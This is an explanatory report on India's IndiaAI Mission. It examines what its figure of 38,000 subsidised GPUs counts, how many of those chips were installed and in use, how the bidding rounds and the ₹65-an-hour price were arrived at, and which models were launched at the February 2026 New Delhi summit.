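# The IndiaAI Mission: shared computing power and Indian-built AI models at the 2026 New Delhi summit

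## What the IndiaAI Mission is and what was announced in February 2026

The IndiaAI Mission is a five-year programme through which the Indian government subsidises the rental of AI chips and helps Indian companies and universities build their own AI models. The cabinet approved it on 7 March 2024 with a budget of ₹10,371.92 crore (about 104 billion rupees), and the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) runs it. In February 2026, the government hosted an international AI summit in New Delhi, where it said the programme offered more than 38,000 chips at ₹65 an hour, promised 20,000 more, and presented a set of new models that officials called sovereign. Much of the argument about the Mission since then has been over what these figures and the word "sovereign" mean.

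### Terms and units

Indian officials count money, people and machine time in lakh (100,000) and crore (10 million), so ₹10,371.92 crore is 103.7 billion rupees.

The chips are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). Engineers first built them to draw images on screens, which, like AI work, involves a very large number of small calculations at once. The Mission also offers 1,050 tensor processing units (TPUs), chips designed specifically for AI, according to *Democratising AI in India* (2026) from the Press Information Bureau (PIB), the government's press office.

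A language model consists of a very long list of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and the rules for combining them. It processes text as tokens, each of which may be a whole word or only a few letters. Developers train the model by running an enormous quantity of text through it, having it predict each next token, and adjusting the parameters slightly each time to improve its predictions. Training a large model takes hundreds or thousands of GPUs running for weeks or months. The parameter count is a rough measure of a model's size and often appears in its name. Sarvam 105B, for example, has 105 billion parameters.

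Inference is running a trained model to answer requests. Each answer takes little computing time compared with training, but a popular model can answer so many requests that inference ends up using more computing time than training did.

A foundation model is a large model that people can adapt to many tasks, from translation to answering a bank's customers. A model has open weights if its developer publishes the parameters for anyone to download and run. Otherwise, users have to send their requests to computers that the developer controls. A company new to the field can also adapt an open-weights model for far less than it would cost to train one from scratch.

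### The seven parts and their budgets

The cabinet's announcement, PMINDIA's *Cabinet approves ambitious IndiaAI mission to strengthen the AI innovation ecosystem*, gave the total budget and described the mission's seven parts, without giving a budget for any of them. Jitin Prasada, a junior minister, provided the breakdown nine months later, in a December 2024 written answer to the Lok Sabha, the lower house of parliament. Agrawal (2024), in *Big chunk of India AI Mission fund to go into AI compute*, reported this as the first such disclosure. The figures below come from MeitY's *Progress of IndiaAI Mission* (2024), an answer to the Rajya Sabha, the upper house, later that month.

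| Part | Purpose | Planned sum (₹ crore) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute Capacity | Shared GPUs for start-ups, researchers and others | 4,563.36 | 44.0% |
| Innovation Centre | Indian foundation models | 1,971.37 | 19.0% |
| Startup Financing | Money for AI companies at every stage | 1,942.50 | 18.7% |
| FutureSkills | University courses, fellowships, teaching labs | 882.94 | 8.5% |
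| Application Development Initiative | AI tools for problems that public bodies put forward | 689.05 | 6.6% |
| Datasets Platform | One site for non-personal datasets | 199.55 | 1.9% |
| Safe & Trusted AI | Tools and guidelines for responsible use | 20.46 | 0.2% |
| Overheads and contingency | | 102.69 | 1.0% |
| Total | | 10,371.92 | |

More than four-fifths of the mission's money goes to computing power, models and start-up finance. For computing power, the cabinet set a target of 10,000 or more GPUs, "built through public-private partnership". In practice, approved users rent the chips by the hour from private cloud companies, and the government pays part of the bill. The government also approves the companies and agrees prices with them, a process Indian officials call empanelment.

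The Innovation Centre supports model-building. Another reply in the Parliament of India's online library lists the same ₹1,971.37 crore under the heading "Foundation Models". Startup Financing was slower to start. In February 2025, eleven months after approval, the ministry was still describing consultations on how the scheme should work.

The mission's smaller parts include a datasets platform, the website AIKosh, which held 7,541 datasets and 273 models in February 2026, according to PIB. FutureSkills is meant to support 500 doctoral students, 5,000 postgraduates and 8,000 undergraduates, and it equips teaching labs in smaller cities. The applications part opened in August 2024 with a competition that drew 900 entries on themes including healthcare, farming and disaster management. Safe & Trusted AI has a budget one-fifth the size of the overheads budget. By the end of 2024 it had chosen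 eight projects, most of them at universities, including work on making a trained model forget particular data and a toolkit for auditing algorithms.

All these sums are five-year plans, and annual budgets have been well below the planned pace. Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026) notes that the government cut the 2025–26 allocation from ₹2,000 crore to ₹800 crore.

The total appears in English-language coverage as both $1.25 billion and about $1.14 billion. Both figures are conversions of the same 103.7 billion rupees, the first at about 83 rupees to the dollar and the second at about 91, so the $110 million gap does not indicate a cut. The higher figure dates from the mission's approval, when it appeared in iTnews Asia's *India approves AI mission with US$1.25 million investment*. That headline should read "billion".

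### Who runs it

The minister in charge is Ashwini Vaishnaw, who also holds the railways and broadcasting portfolios. A unit called IndiaAI handles the day-to-day work. It is formally an "independent business division" of the Digital India Corporation, a not-for-profit company that MeitY set up, so the Mission is run from outside the ministry's own departments but remains under the ministry's control.

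Abhishek Singh, a career civil servant, was chief executive of IndiaAI at the time of the summit, and Digital India's *Archive Press Releases* (2026) names him in that post on 7 February. An order of 31 March moved him to the National Testing Agency, which runs India's large entrance examinations, as *Abhishek Singh of IndiaAI Mission named director general of National Testing Agency* (2026) reported. The government had no successor ready, and the post stayed empty until the beginning of June. Saurabh Vijay then took it as an "additional charge" while remaining head of the Unique Identification Authority of India, which issues Aadhaar identity numbers, according to IndianMandarins' *UIDAI CEO gets additional charge of CEO AI Mission* (2026). Sudeep Shrivastava, a joint secretary at MeitY, became chief operating officer at the same time, as webindia123's *UIDAI CEO Saurabh Vijay takes charge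 as CEO of IndiaAI Mission* (2026) recorded. Most of the officials below the minister who are now responsible for the summit's promises were therefore not in charge when he made them.

### The summit of 16–20 February 2026

The India AI Impact Summit took place at Bharat Mandapam, a convention centre in New Delhi. Earlier summits in the series were held in Britain, South Korea and France, and the Indian government presented this one as the first in the Global South. Prime Minister Narendra Modi opened the accompanying exhibition on 16 February. PIB's *India's AI Moment* (2026), issued the next day, reported more than 20 heads of state and 60 ministers attending.

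The main announcement about computing power came on 17 February, when Vaishnaw said that India would add 20,000 GPUs to its existing 38,000 "in the coming weeks". Digital India's *India to Add 20,000 GPUs Beyond Existing 38,000* (2026) has the same wording, so the deadline was the ministry's own. The addition would bring the total above 58,000, nearly six times the target set in 2024. That figure includes chips that companies have offered for rent, whether or not anyone is using them.

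Only the 20,000 figure was new. PIB had already reported 38,000 GPUs in October 2025, and had published the price of ₹65 an hour in its background paper a week before the summit opened.

The same paper listed the teams that the Mission was supporting to build Indian models. The government had chosen twelve from more than 500 proposals over two rounds: Sarvam AI, Soket AI, Gnani AI, Gan AI, Avaatar AI (the company writes Avataar), BharatGen, Zenteiq, Gen Loop, Intellihealth, Shodh AI, Fractal Analytics and Tech Mahindra Maker's Lab. PIB loosely called all twelve start-ups, although BharatGen is a consortium under the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, a public engineering university, and Maker's Lab belongs to Tech Mahindra, one of India's large IT services companies.

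Four of the twelve, Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket, had models to launch at the summit, according to Construction World's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Tools Courses and Compute Capacity*. Sarvam's two language models, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, drew the most attention. Kashmir Life's *IndiaAI Mission*, citing a ministry reply to the Rajya Sabha, reports that BharatGen brought Param2, which covers 22 Indian languages.

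PIB wrote that many of the models on show "have been rated better across multiple parameters" (meaning criteria) than leading international systems. It did not name the models, the rival systems or the tests, so nobody can check the claim as it stands. Construction World's claim is narrower and can be tested. It reported that in some cases the models beat leading ones on benchmarks for Indian languages, especially in reading documents.

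Vaishnaw also told the summit that he expected more than $200 billion of investment in Indian AI over the following two years. That forecast is about 160 times the Mission's entire budget. It covers the whole industry and should not be attributed to the Mission.

### Main events, March 2024 to December 2026

- 7 March 2024: The cabinet approves the Mission, with a target of at least 10,000 GPUs.
- 16 August 2024: IndiaAI invites cloud companies to offer GPUs for rent. Nineteen have bid by the close on 28 November.
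- 7 February 2025: Vaishnaw tells the Rajya Sabha that ten qualified bidders have offered 18,693 GPUs and that a call for proposals to build Indian models is open, in MeitY's *Current Status of AI Hardware Infrastructure* (2025).
- April and May 2025: The government selects its first four model-builders, Sarvam on 26 April and then Soket, Gnani and Gan, according to a compilation of official releases on the website veda.ng.
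- July 2025: The GPU count reaches 34,381, from 14 companies, as reported in Storyboard18's *IndiaAI Mission adds over 34,000 GPUs, backs 500+ proposals for foundation models*.
- October 2025: The official count reaches 38,000.
- 16–20 February 2026: The New Delhi summit. Vaishnaw promises 20,000 more GPUs, and Sarvam, BharatGen and others launch models.
- 31 March 2026: The government transfers Abhishek Singh. Saurabh Vijay takes over in early June.
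- 12 June 2026: Avataar launches Varya, a video-generating model with 14 billion parameters, an event covered in The Pioneer's *India won't be second to anybody in developing AI models* (2026).
- 22 July 2026: Vaishnaw informs parliament that the number of model proposals chosen for support has risen to 20 and that 237 projects have received grants of computing time, 93.18 lakh GPU-hours in all, as the news agency ANI reported in *IndiaAI Mission* (2026).
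- October 2026: MeitY is holding a bidding round for 10,000 new GPUs while a senior official complains of too little demand in India for the existing ones, in Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026).
- 9 November 2026: The government is considering whether to ask defence, aerospace and other critical sectors to prefer Indian models, according to Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models in critical sectors* (2026).
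- November 2026: Sarvam announces a service for running open-weight models, several of them Chinese. The dispute that follows is the subject of an essay by Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan, in *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*
- 26 November 2026: MeitY's top civil servant, S. Krishnan, launches the Chariot-1 language and speech models. Prokerala's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026) describes their developer, Chariot Artificial Intelligence, as one of the first four teams selected, so it is presumably one of the four of 2025 under a new name.

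## What the figure of 38,000 GPUs counts

The 38,000 GPUs are chips that private cloud companies have offered to rent out through the Mission at government-approved prices. Official texts call them "onboarded". Digital India's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Ecosystem with Affordable Compute and Startup Support*, for example, describes more than 38,000 as "onboarded through the AI compute portal", the website where users apply for computing time. A chip can be onboarded before the company has bought it. The company must then buy the chip, install it and connect it to the portal, and IndiaAI must assign it to a user, before it is put to use.

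| Quantity | Meaning | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Offered ("onboarded") | An approved company has agreed to supply the chip at the Mission's price | 38,231 (March 2026) |
| Installed | The chip is running in a data centre | About 17,300 (June 2025) |
| Connected | Users can book the chip through the portal | Reports on single companies only (June 2025) |
| Assigned | IndiaAI has granted the chip to a particular user | 12,638 (March 2026) |
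| In use | The user is making use of it | 7,418 (March 2026) |

On these figures, about one in five onboarded GPUs was in use in March 2026. The installed count dates from nine months before the usage figures, and the number installed had almost certainly risen by then.

### From a company's bid to a researcher's job

MeitY's *Union Minister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives* (2025) reports that nineteen companies answered IndiaAI's first call for empanelment. Six failed the basic eligibility check, and the other thirteen presented their plans to a technical committee, which passed ten. Officials opened those ten companies' price bids on 22 January 2025.

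Each company quoted an hourly price for every type of chip it wanted to supply, with separate prices for rental on demand and for one, six or twelve months. The published results cover 30 categories, such as a single Nvidia H100 or a server holding eight of them. The lowest bid in a category is called the L1 rate. The lowest bidder gets first place on the panel, and other bidders can supply the same chip only if they match that rate. E2E Networks, an Indian cloud company, set the L1 rate for a single H100 in the SXM version by bidding ₹170 an hour. Companies stay on the panel for 36 months, and both sides can agree to extend this by 12.

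The approved companies then had six months to install their machines. The first group's deadline was 7 August 2025, counted from a letter of intent dated 7 February, according to Indian Infrastructure's *More than 17,000 GPUs installed under IndiaAI Mission*. The companies also had to link their systems to the portal through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another.

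Start-ups, small and medium-sized firms, researchers, students and public bodies may apply on the portal to use the chips. IndiaAI checks whether the applicant is eligible, how many hours the project needs and how much subsidy the applicant wants, and larger requests go through an extra review (Singh, 2026, *India's AI compute race*). A successful applicant then rents the chips from one of the approved companies, and the Mission pays up to 40% of the bill.

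The companies keep ownership of the machines. They buy the chips, house and power them, and bear the loss when nobody rents them. Under the original terms, the government pays only towards the time that approved users take up, so it can raise the onboarded total at almost no cost by accepting another offer. Veda.ng, a personal website that has collected the Mission's official papers, similarly argues that both sides can announce the next capacity target before anyone publishes how much of the last one was used.

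The Indian state owns some AI computers, but they are separate from the 38,000 GPUs. The best known is AIRAWAT, a supercomputer that MeitY listed in February 2025 as having 320 Nvidia A100 chips. The government has also ordered a large AI system for its own data centre at Shastri Park in Delhi, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026).

### How the count reached 38,231

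Officials gave several totals for the first round of bidding. CIOTechOutlook's *India Advances AI Mission with Indigenous Models and Enhanced GPU Power* (2025) quotes Vaishnaw as announcing at the end of January 2025 that "we have actually empanelled 18,693 GPUs". In a written answer to parliament a week later, he said only that qualified bidders had "submitted" that number for empanelment.

In March, MeitY's *Democratization of AI Infrastructure* (2025), another parliamentary answer, gave a lower total of 14,517 GPUs on offer at L1 rates. The other 4,176 of the 18,693 GPUs were most likely chips whose owners had not agreed to match the lowest bid. Inshorts' *India AI Mission secures 14,000 GPUs for compute capacity* supports this reading, since it reports that about 14,000 GPUs were available after the ten firms had matched prices. A PIB background text from the same month nevertheless described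 a computing facility "equipped with 18,693" GPUs.

By the end of May the first-round total had risen back to 18,417, according to MeitY's *India's Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025). The ministry did not explain the increase. Perhaps more bidders had accepted the L1 rates by then.

The second round drew bids for about 18,000 GPUs. Abhishek Singh expected about 15,000 of them to pass the technical and price checks, the business site Inc42 reported in *IndiaAI Mission*. In the end 15,916 passed, from seven companies, which brought the GPU total to 34,333. The number of approved companies rose from ten to fourteen, because three of the seven (Locuz, Vensysco and Yotta) were already on the panel. By July 2025 the official GPU total was 34,381.

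The third round added far fewer GPUs than officials had expected. Aryan's *India Likely to Possess 46K GPUs in a Fortnight* (2025) reported that they expected a total of about 46,000 by 10 June 2025. No new company won approval, and those already on the panel added 3,850 chips, according to TelecomLive's *Third tender set to add 3,800 GPUs to IndiaAI GPU cluster*.

| Bidding round | GPUs added | Total afterwards |
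|---|---|---|
| First (January 2025) | 18,693 offered; 14,517 at L1 rates in March; 18,417 in May | 18,417 |
| Second (May 2025) | 15,916 | 34,333, revised to 34,381 by July |
| Third (by October 2025) | 3,850 | 38,231 |

The figure of 38,000 GPUs is a running total of accepted offers, with nothing subtracted for chips that arrived late or not at all. Adding the 3,850 in the last line of the table to the July total of 34,381 gives exactly 38,231, the number that a minister gave parliament in March 2026, as reported in *IndiaAI Mission Onboards 38,231 GPUs, Approves 190 Projects to Boost Ecosystem* (2026).

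The supply of GPUs also depends heavily on one company. Mint reported in July 2025 that Yotta accounted for nearly 17,000 of the 34,333 GPUs, or about half. A delay at Yotta therefore affects users far more than a delay at most of the other thirteen suppliers.

### Which chips they are

The chips used to train a large AI model share a single calculation and constantly exchange results, so they need a lot of memory and very fast links between them. Once trained, a small or medium-sized model can answer requests while running on a single, much cheaper chip.

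The Mission's catalogue contains both chips that can train large models and chips meant mainly for inference. Of the 18,693 GPUs in the first round, 12,896 were Nvidia H100s and 1,480 were H200s, which are similar but have more memory. Both can train large models, as can AMD's MI300X and MI325X, which were also in the round. The rest included older or smaller types: Intel's Gaudi 2, Nvidia's A100, L40S and L4, and Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia2. The L4 and Inferentia2 are mainly inference chips. MeitY classed 15,120 of the 18,693 as "high precision".

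Yotta's share of the second round included 8,192 B200s, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. The third round added 1,300 H100s, 800 H200s, 700 L4s and the Mission's 1,050 TPUs, which are Google's Trillium chips. The official GPU total includes these TPUs.

The H100s, H200s and B200s in these lists total 24,668, or almost two-thirds of 38,231. This total is rough because a few first-round chips dropped out later and the lists do not break down the remainder of the second round. Before the summit, PIB described the pool as "more than 38,000 high-end GPUs". That figure is at least 4,000 too high if one accepts MeitY's own classification and leaves out the L4s.

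Omprakash Subbarao, head of FSID CORE, a research and development arm of the Indian Institute of Science, made the opposite complaint. He told Singh that a major portion of the available GPUs are better suited to inference than to training frontier models. That is wrong on paper, but it may fairly describe what an ordinary applicant can get, since the best chips were the most likely to be already allocated or still on order. Sarvam alone took 4,096 H100s, and the 8,192 B200s had only been promised when they were added to the count.

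The Mission's GPUs are also spread over many companies' data centres, but a large training run needs its GPUs in one place, on one fast network. E2E committed 1,256 GPUs of five types in the first round, including 700 H100s. A team that wanted 2,000 linked H100s could not get them from E2E or make up the difference with idle chips at another company.

### How many the companies had installed

In February 2025 MeitY told parliament that 14,461 of the first 18,693 GPUs were already in place on the bidders' own premises and "available for immediate use". (This figure happens to be close to the 14,517 of the following month, but that one measures price and not installation.)

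Four months later the number was not much higher. About 17,300 GPUs were running in June 2025, roughly half of the 34,333 that the government had just announced. Abhishek Singh gave the figure at a meeting with the cloud companies, which the Economic Times, an Indian business daily, reported and Inc42's *Over 17K GPUs Installed Under IndiaAI Mission* summarised. Progress varied a great deal from company to company:

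- E2E said that all 1,256 of its GPUs had been available from the first day.
- Yotta had installed about half of its allocation, and NxtGen 51%.
- Jio Platforms, part of the Reliance group, had installed none. It was still buying 752 H200s and 268 MI300Xs.
- CtrlS had shown purchase orders but had not confirmed any installation.
- Cyfuture, which joined in the second round, had 80 of its 1,184 GPUs running and expected to need three or four months for the others.

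Cyfuture had made the lowest bid in every category it entered in the second round, and other companies had to match its prices. This is awkward for the Mission because Cyfuture had so far put only 80 chips into service.

The new machines also went largely to a few big users. Yotta had delivered 1,504 H100s to Sarvam, plus 108 spares, and 200 to Bhashini, the government's translation service. Yotta was due to deliver Sarvam's remaining 2,592 by 10 July.

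The companies also had to connect their machines to the portal. Yotta had finished, NxtGen had connected the machines it had installed, and Cyfuture was still working on it. Jio expected to finish in the third quarter of 2025. Indian Infrastructure reported that CtrlS had not yet started, but Inc42 reported that the company claimed to have finished.

### How many are in use

The best figures on use come from a letter IndiaAI sent to the cloud companies, which The Economic Times reported on in March 2026. According to veda.ng, the companies had committed 33,099 GPUs, IndiaAI had assigned 12,638 of them (38%), and 7,418 (22%) were in use. Veda.ng cautions that these figures remain a press report until MeitY publishes them. They fit what a senior official told Business Standard in October 2026: "There is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now."

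The letter's starting figure is about 5,100 lower than the total reported to parliament in the same month. If companies had withdrawn some of their offers, officials did not lower their count to match.

Of the 25,681 committed GPUs that were not in use, 20,461 had no user assigned to them and 5,220 had a user who was not using them. Most of the idle GPUs were therefore due to late installation, too few applications or slow approval, and only about a fifth to people who had obtained GPUs and not used them. The figures cannot separate the first three causes, because a chip still in a supplier's warehouse and a working chip that nobody wants both appear as committed and unassigned.

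The number of assigned GPUs also seems to change in large steps. In late 2025 the Mission's portal listed 21,986 GPUs as assigned, over 9,000 more than the letter did. The two sources may define "assigned" differently, but the end of a single large project would also lower the count noticeably. Sarvam's six months with 4,096 GPUs, counted from the last planned delivery in July 2025, would have ended around January 2026.

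According to *IndiaAI allocates Rs 111 crore in GPU subsidies*, a press report reposted on an online forum, two users received nearly all of the first ₹111 crore in subsidies that IndiaAI granted. Sarvam received nearly ₹99 crore, and a user at a government institution received more than ₹11 crore. One researcher's whole project cost ₹284, about the price of two hours on an A100, an older GPU.

### A check in GPU-hours

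Government replies to parliament also show that IndiaAI had approved 93.18 lakh (9.3 million) GPU-hours for 237 projects by July 2026. Running without a break, 38,000 GPUs would provide about 333 million GPU-hours a year (38,000 × 24 × 365). The approved time is 2.8% of that, or what about 1,060 GPUs would provide in a year of continuous use. The average approval was about 39,000 GPU-hours per project, enough to keep one eight-GPU server busy for nearly seven months.

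The 2.8% is misleading on its own, because the 9.3 million hours can hardly include Sarvam's grant. Running 4,096 GPUs for six months takes 4,096 × 4,380 hours, or about 17.9 million, nearly twice the total for all 237 projects. That figure counts every hour of the day, and Sarvam was billed on the same basis. Press reports cited by veda.ng put the full bill for its computing time at ₹246.71 crore, or ₹138 an hour over 17.9 million hours, and the L1 rate for a six-month rental of an H100 SXM in the first round was ₹139.

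The usage figures lead to the same conclusion. The 7,418 GPUs in use in March 2026 would use 9.3 million GPU-hours in 52 days, so the total for the 237 projects must leave out a great deal of computing time.

IndiaAI most likely counts the model-building teams separately. ANI's report of a ministerial reply of August 2026 lists the 237 projects with subsidised computing time apart from the 20 proposals for foundation models. However, the early list of subsidies included Sarvam in the same total as everyone else. Alternatively, the unit may be different. MeitY's price tables treat a server with eight GPUs as a single item, and if officials recorded an hour on such a server as one hour, Sarvam's 17.9 million hours would fall to 2.2 million and fit inside the total. ANI's report does not settle which explanation is right, but separate counting is the simpler one.

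Adding Sarvam's hours brings the approved total to about 27 million hours, or 8% of one year's capacity, and grants to the other model-builders would raise it further. The 22% in IndiaAI's letter is therefore a better guide to how much of the pool was in use than the 2.8%, which covers only ordinary start-ups, researchers and public bodies.

Most of the onboarded GPUs, about 30,800, were not in use in March 2026. IndiaAI would need nearly 7,000 more projects of average size to keep those GPUs in use for a year. It had approved 190 projects by that March and 237 by July.

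### Why so few are in use

TelecomLive's *Underused GPUs raise questions about IndiaAI capacity build-out*, a summary of the March report, gives three reasons for the underuse: the companies were slow to deploy the chips, IndiaAI was slow to allocate them, and the firms that wanted them were short of money.

The delay in deployment is well documented, at least for 2025. Slow allocation is harder to measure, since none of these reports gives the time an application takes. But according to veda.ng, the Takshashila Institution warned in 2025 that difficult eligibility rules would leave the Mission's chips underused. Extra review also applies to large requests, which come from the projects that could put the pool's chips to use quickly.

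Abhijeet Kate, co-founder of the consultancy digiCloud Solutions, told Singh that the subsidy typically covers 40–60% of the cost. Users may therefore have to pay as much as 60% themselves, which a university laboratory or a young company may not be able to afford, however low the hourly price.

Kate also made a more specific complaint, telling Singh that a seven-day cap on each lease makes it risky to fine-tune a model, which means training a finished model a little further on specialised data. If the lease ends in the middle of a run, the team has to save its work, obtain another machine and resume from the saved point. The cap cannot apply to everyone, as Sarvam had its chips for six months and the L1 price lists run to a year. But it suits smaller users badly. Kate estimates that training still takes about 80% of the GPU-hours, but that more than 60% of the start-ups asking for access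 want to run chatbots and similar services. Such a service has to be available every day, and its owner has usually promised customers a fixed price for much longer than a week.

The complaint about reliability has less evidence behind it. Subbarao said that the Mission had not yet completely solved the problem of making its computers reliable, and asked for service-level agreements, contracts in which a supplier guarantees that machines will be available for a stated share of the time. His example was a series of past failures at AIRAWAT, a government supercomputer, but those failures are little evidence of how reliable Yotta's or E2E's data centres are.

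People who want the system changed disagree about how. Subbarao fears that first-come-first-served allocation favours institutions with staff who know how to write proposals. He would give researchers in language technology and AI safety a basic allowance with very little paperwork, and give start-ups more GPU time as they show results. Hari Balaji, a partner at the consultancy EY India, would concentrate the subsidised GPUs on "a few deserving players", because building frontier models depends so heavily on scale. Balaji's plan would put more of the GPUs to use sooner, since two more grants the size of Sarvam's would have more than doubled the number in use in March. Subbarao's would do more for the people the Mission describes as its main users, but would barely raise the utilisation rate.

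MeitY's officials have responded mostly by pointing to future demand. In March 2026, the month of the Economic Times report, Abhishek Singh said that India might need up to 200,000 GPUs as AI reached millions of users, according to *MeitY's Abhishek Singh* (Priyadarshini, 2026). By October the ministry was treating weak demand as a problem for the suppliers. Officials told Business Standard that it had accepted the industry's request to sell computing time abroad at commercial rates, so that the companies could stay profitable until Indian demand grew. They also said that the government would buy computing time in advance in the new bidding round. These measures protect the owners of idle chips but do not change the seven-day lease or the time it takes to approve an application.

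### Idle chips and a shortage at the same time

In the same month that the official complained of low uptake, Indian founders complained that they could not get GPUs. Sheetal Lalwani, chief operating officer of the payments company Juspay, said in Business Standard's *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (2026) that the company was "bottlenecked" and faced a wait of three to six months. Two days after that article, *Hyperscaler Heaven?*, by the American research firm Rhodium Group, described India's domestic computing capacity as "severely underutilized at home, despite subsidized rates".

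Both can be true, because the founders were mostly not looking for what the Mission has to spare. Several of them wanted to buy chips. CynLr, a robotics company, waits three or four months for each card it orders, and it needs those cards on its own bench, so renting time on a server in Navi Mumbai would not help. Juspay wants to run open models on GPUs that it controls, so that its costs stay fixed however heavily it uses them, and for that it needs the same machines for years. Rahul Agarwalla of the investment firm SenseAI Ventures told the newspaper that buyers now do best with three-year commitments, which are far longer than a seven-day lease.

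Some of the Mission's "idle" chips may also be awaiting delivery, like other buyers' orders. If a cloud company has offered 1,000 GPUs that haven't arrived, the onboarded total includes them even though nobody can use them yet. The most important omission from the published figures is how many of the unassigned GPUs were undelivered and how many were switched on and waiting for a customer. The official's remark about uptake and the decision to let suppliers sell abroad suggest that by October 2026 a good number were working but had no customers.

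The Mission's main attraction is a low hourly rate, but Agarwalla said cost is not a problem for most start-ups in their first year, because they receive free credits from commercial cloud companies. A founder with free credits has little reason to apply to a government portal, wait for approval and then pay 60% of the bill.

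## What an hour costs and who pays

The advertised price of ₹65 an hour (about 70 US cents) is an average over many types of chip, after a 40% government subsidy. Subsidised users pay ₹92 an hour for an H100, the chip most used to train large models, and ₹174 for the newer B200. The cloud companies receive the L1 (lowest-bid) rates, which are ₹153 for the H100 and ₹291 for the B200. Developers of foundation models probably pay nothing, although the published figures conflict.

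### How officials arrive at ₹65

Vaishnaw gave the clearest definition in a July 2025 Lok Sabha reply, which the news agency IANS covered in *IndiaAI Mission*. He put the average subsidised rate at about ₹65 an hour and the H100 rate at ₹92. The L1 rate for an H100 was then ₹153, and subtracting the 40% subsidy gives ₹91.80, so both of his figures must be prices after subsidy. The average before subsidy would be about ₹108.

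Earlier official figures are consistent with this calculation. A ministerial answer in February (Rajya Sabha, 2025) gave the average bid as ₹115.85. In March MeitY rounded this to ₹115 and said the 40% support had yet to be deducted, which leaves the user paying ₹69. Vaishnaw advertised ₹67 when he launched the portal that month, according to Millennium Post's *GPUs will be available at Rs 67/hr on IndiaAI compute portal*. The second round of bidding then cut most rates by a tenth, and the official average fell to ₹65.

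Veda.ng instead interprets the ₹65 as the actual price of a few entry-level chips on a one-month rental. Some of those chips do cost about that much, but Vaishnaw's reply makes clear that he meant an average.

The ₹65 average cannot be what the average chip in the pool cost a user renting by the hour. At their subsidised on-demand rates, the first round's 12,896 H100s and the second round's 8,192 B200s would bring the average for all 34,381 GPUs in the pool in July 2025 to about ₹81, even if every other chip were free. Officials more likely averaged the entries in the price list, where a single cheap L4 counts as much as thousands of B200s, and included the lower rates for long rentals. The 20 single-chip entries in IndiaAI's *Price Calculator*, as it stood in October 2026, average ₹153 an hour on demand and ₹116 on a twelve-month rental, or ₹92 and ₹70 after subsidy.

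### Rates for particular chips

The table gives L1 rates in rupees per hour for one chip. The January 2025 rates come from PIB's tender table, the May 2025 rates from MeitY's, and the rest from the calculator. The last column is the October on-demand rate minus 40%.

| Chip | January 2025 | May 2025 | October 2026 | October 2026, twelve-month rental | User pays on demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
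| Nvidia L4 | 50 | 45 | 45 | 24 | 27 |
| Intel Gaudi 2 | 64 | 58 | 58 | 34 | 35 |
| Nvidia L40S | 75 | 68 | 68 | 45 | 41 |
| Nvidia A100 (80 GB) | 151 | 136 | 136 | 81 | 82 |
| Nvidia H200 SXM | 140 | 140 | 140 | 100 | 84 |
| Nvidia H100 SXM | 170 | 153 | 153 | 117 | 92 |
| AMD MI300X | 210 | 168 | 168 | 148 | 101 |
| Nvidia B200 SXM | – | 323 | 291 | 251 | 174 |
| Nvidia B300 SXM | – | – | 351 | 320 | 211 |

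Of these nine chips, only the L4, the Gaudi 2 and the L40S cost an on-demand user less than ₹65 an hour, and none of them is a natural choice for training a large model.

Some of the winning bids are strange. An H200 costs less than an H100, despite its larger memory. Four H200s cost ₹1,020 an hour, and eight cost only ₹105 more. A server with eight A100s of the older 40 GB type costs ₹3,175.66 an hour, about two and a half times as much as a server with eight H100s, at ₹1,224. IndiaAI's *Ready Reckoner for Compute Users* (2026), a guide that matches tasks to chips, suggests that A100 server for reading long scanned documents and for running a 70-billion-parameter model for a few users at a time. A start-up that followed the guide without comparing prices would pay far too much for slower machines. The price is presumably high because very few companies bid in that category.

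In the categories with real competition, prices have been able to fall but not rise, because from the second round on MeitY accepted only bids at or below the existing L1 rates. Cyfuture's winning bids for the H100, the L40S, the Gaudi 2 and the 80 GB A100 were each exactly 10% below the first round's, and its bid for the MI300X was exactly 20% below. In the fourth round, the price of the B200 also fell by exactly 10%, according to telecomlive's *Nvidia B200 GPU prices fall 10% in IndiaAI tender* (2026). These round numbers look more like discounts on the last winning price than estimates of what it costs to run a chip. Executives at some of the qualified bidders told telecomlive that they doubted the prices could last.

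### Whether it is a third of the world price

In February 2026 PIB described ₹65 an hour as "nearly one third of the global average cost". That implies a global average of about ₹195, or $2.15 at the exchange rate then, but PIB gave no source for the average. The comparison seems to go back to January 2025, when PIB compared an Indian price of under ₹100 an hour after subsidy with $2.50 to $3 elsewhere. Vaishnaw used the same foreign price, according to Outlook Business' *AI Compute In India To Cost Less Than Half Of Global Rates*.

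Neither account specifies which chip costs $2.50 to $3 an hour. That price is plausible for an H100 in early 2025 but much too high for an L4. If the chip was an H100, officials were comparing a subsidised average that includes cheaper chips with the full price of an expensive one.

For the H100 alone, the claim is fairly accurate about what the user pays. At the exchange rate of early 2026, the user's price of ₹92 an hour was 34% to 40% of $2.50 to $3. The cloud company's own price of ₹153 was 56% to 67% of that range, and Indian taxpayers covered the difference between the two rupee prices.

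The Mission looks even cheaper when compared with Indian companies' public price lists. Shakti Cloud, Yotta's commercial service, listed an H100 at ₹428 an hour in April 2025. Tata Communications' *Vayu AI Cloud GPU as a Service Price List* lists a server with eight H100s at ₹3,905 an hour, or ₹488 per chip, and one with eight H200s at ₹4,247, or ₹531 per chip. The L1 rate for an H100 is about a third of these H100 prices before any subsidy, and the subsidised rate is about a fifth. Large customers seldom pay list price, so the gap is smaller for them. But for a small Indian company that would otherwise pay list price by the hour, "a third" understates the saving.

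The official discount figures are less reliable. PIB's tender table lists a "market price" beside each L1 rate. The market price for a single H100 SXM is a reasonable ₹480, but for a server with eight of them it is ₹11,208, or ₹1,401 per chip, which raises the discount from 65% to 88%. The ministerial answer of February 2025 gave an average discount of 42% across all chips, which is lower but based on the same market prices.

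### The 40% subsidy and the 100% subsidy

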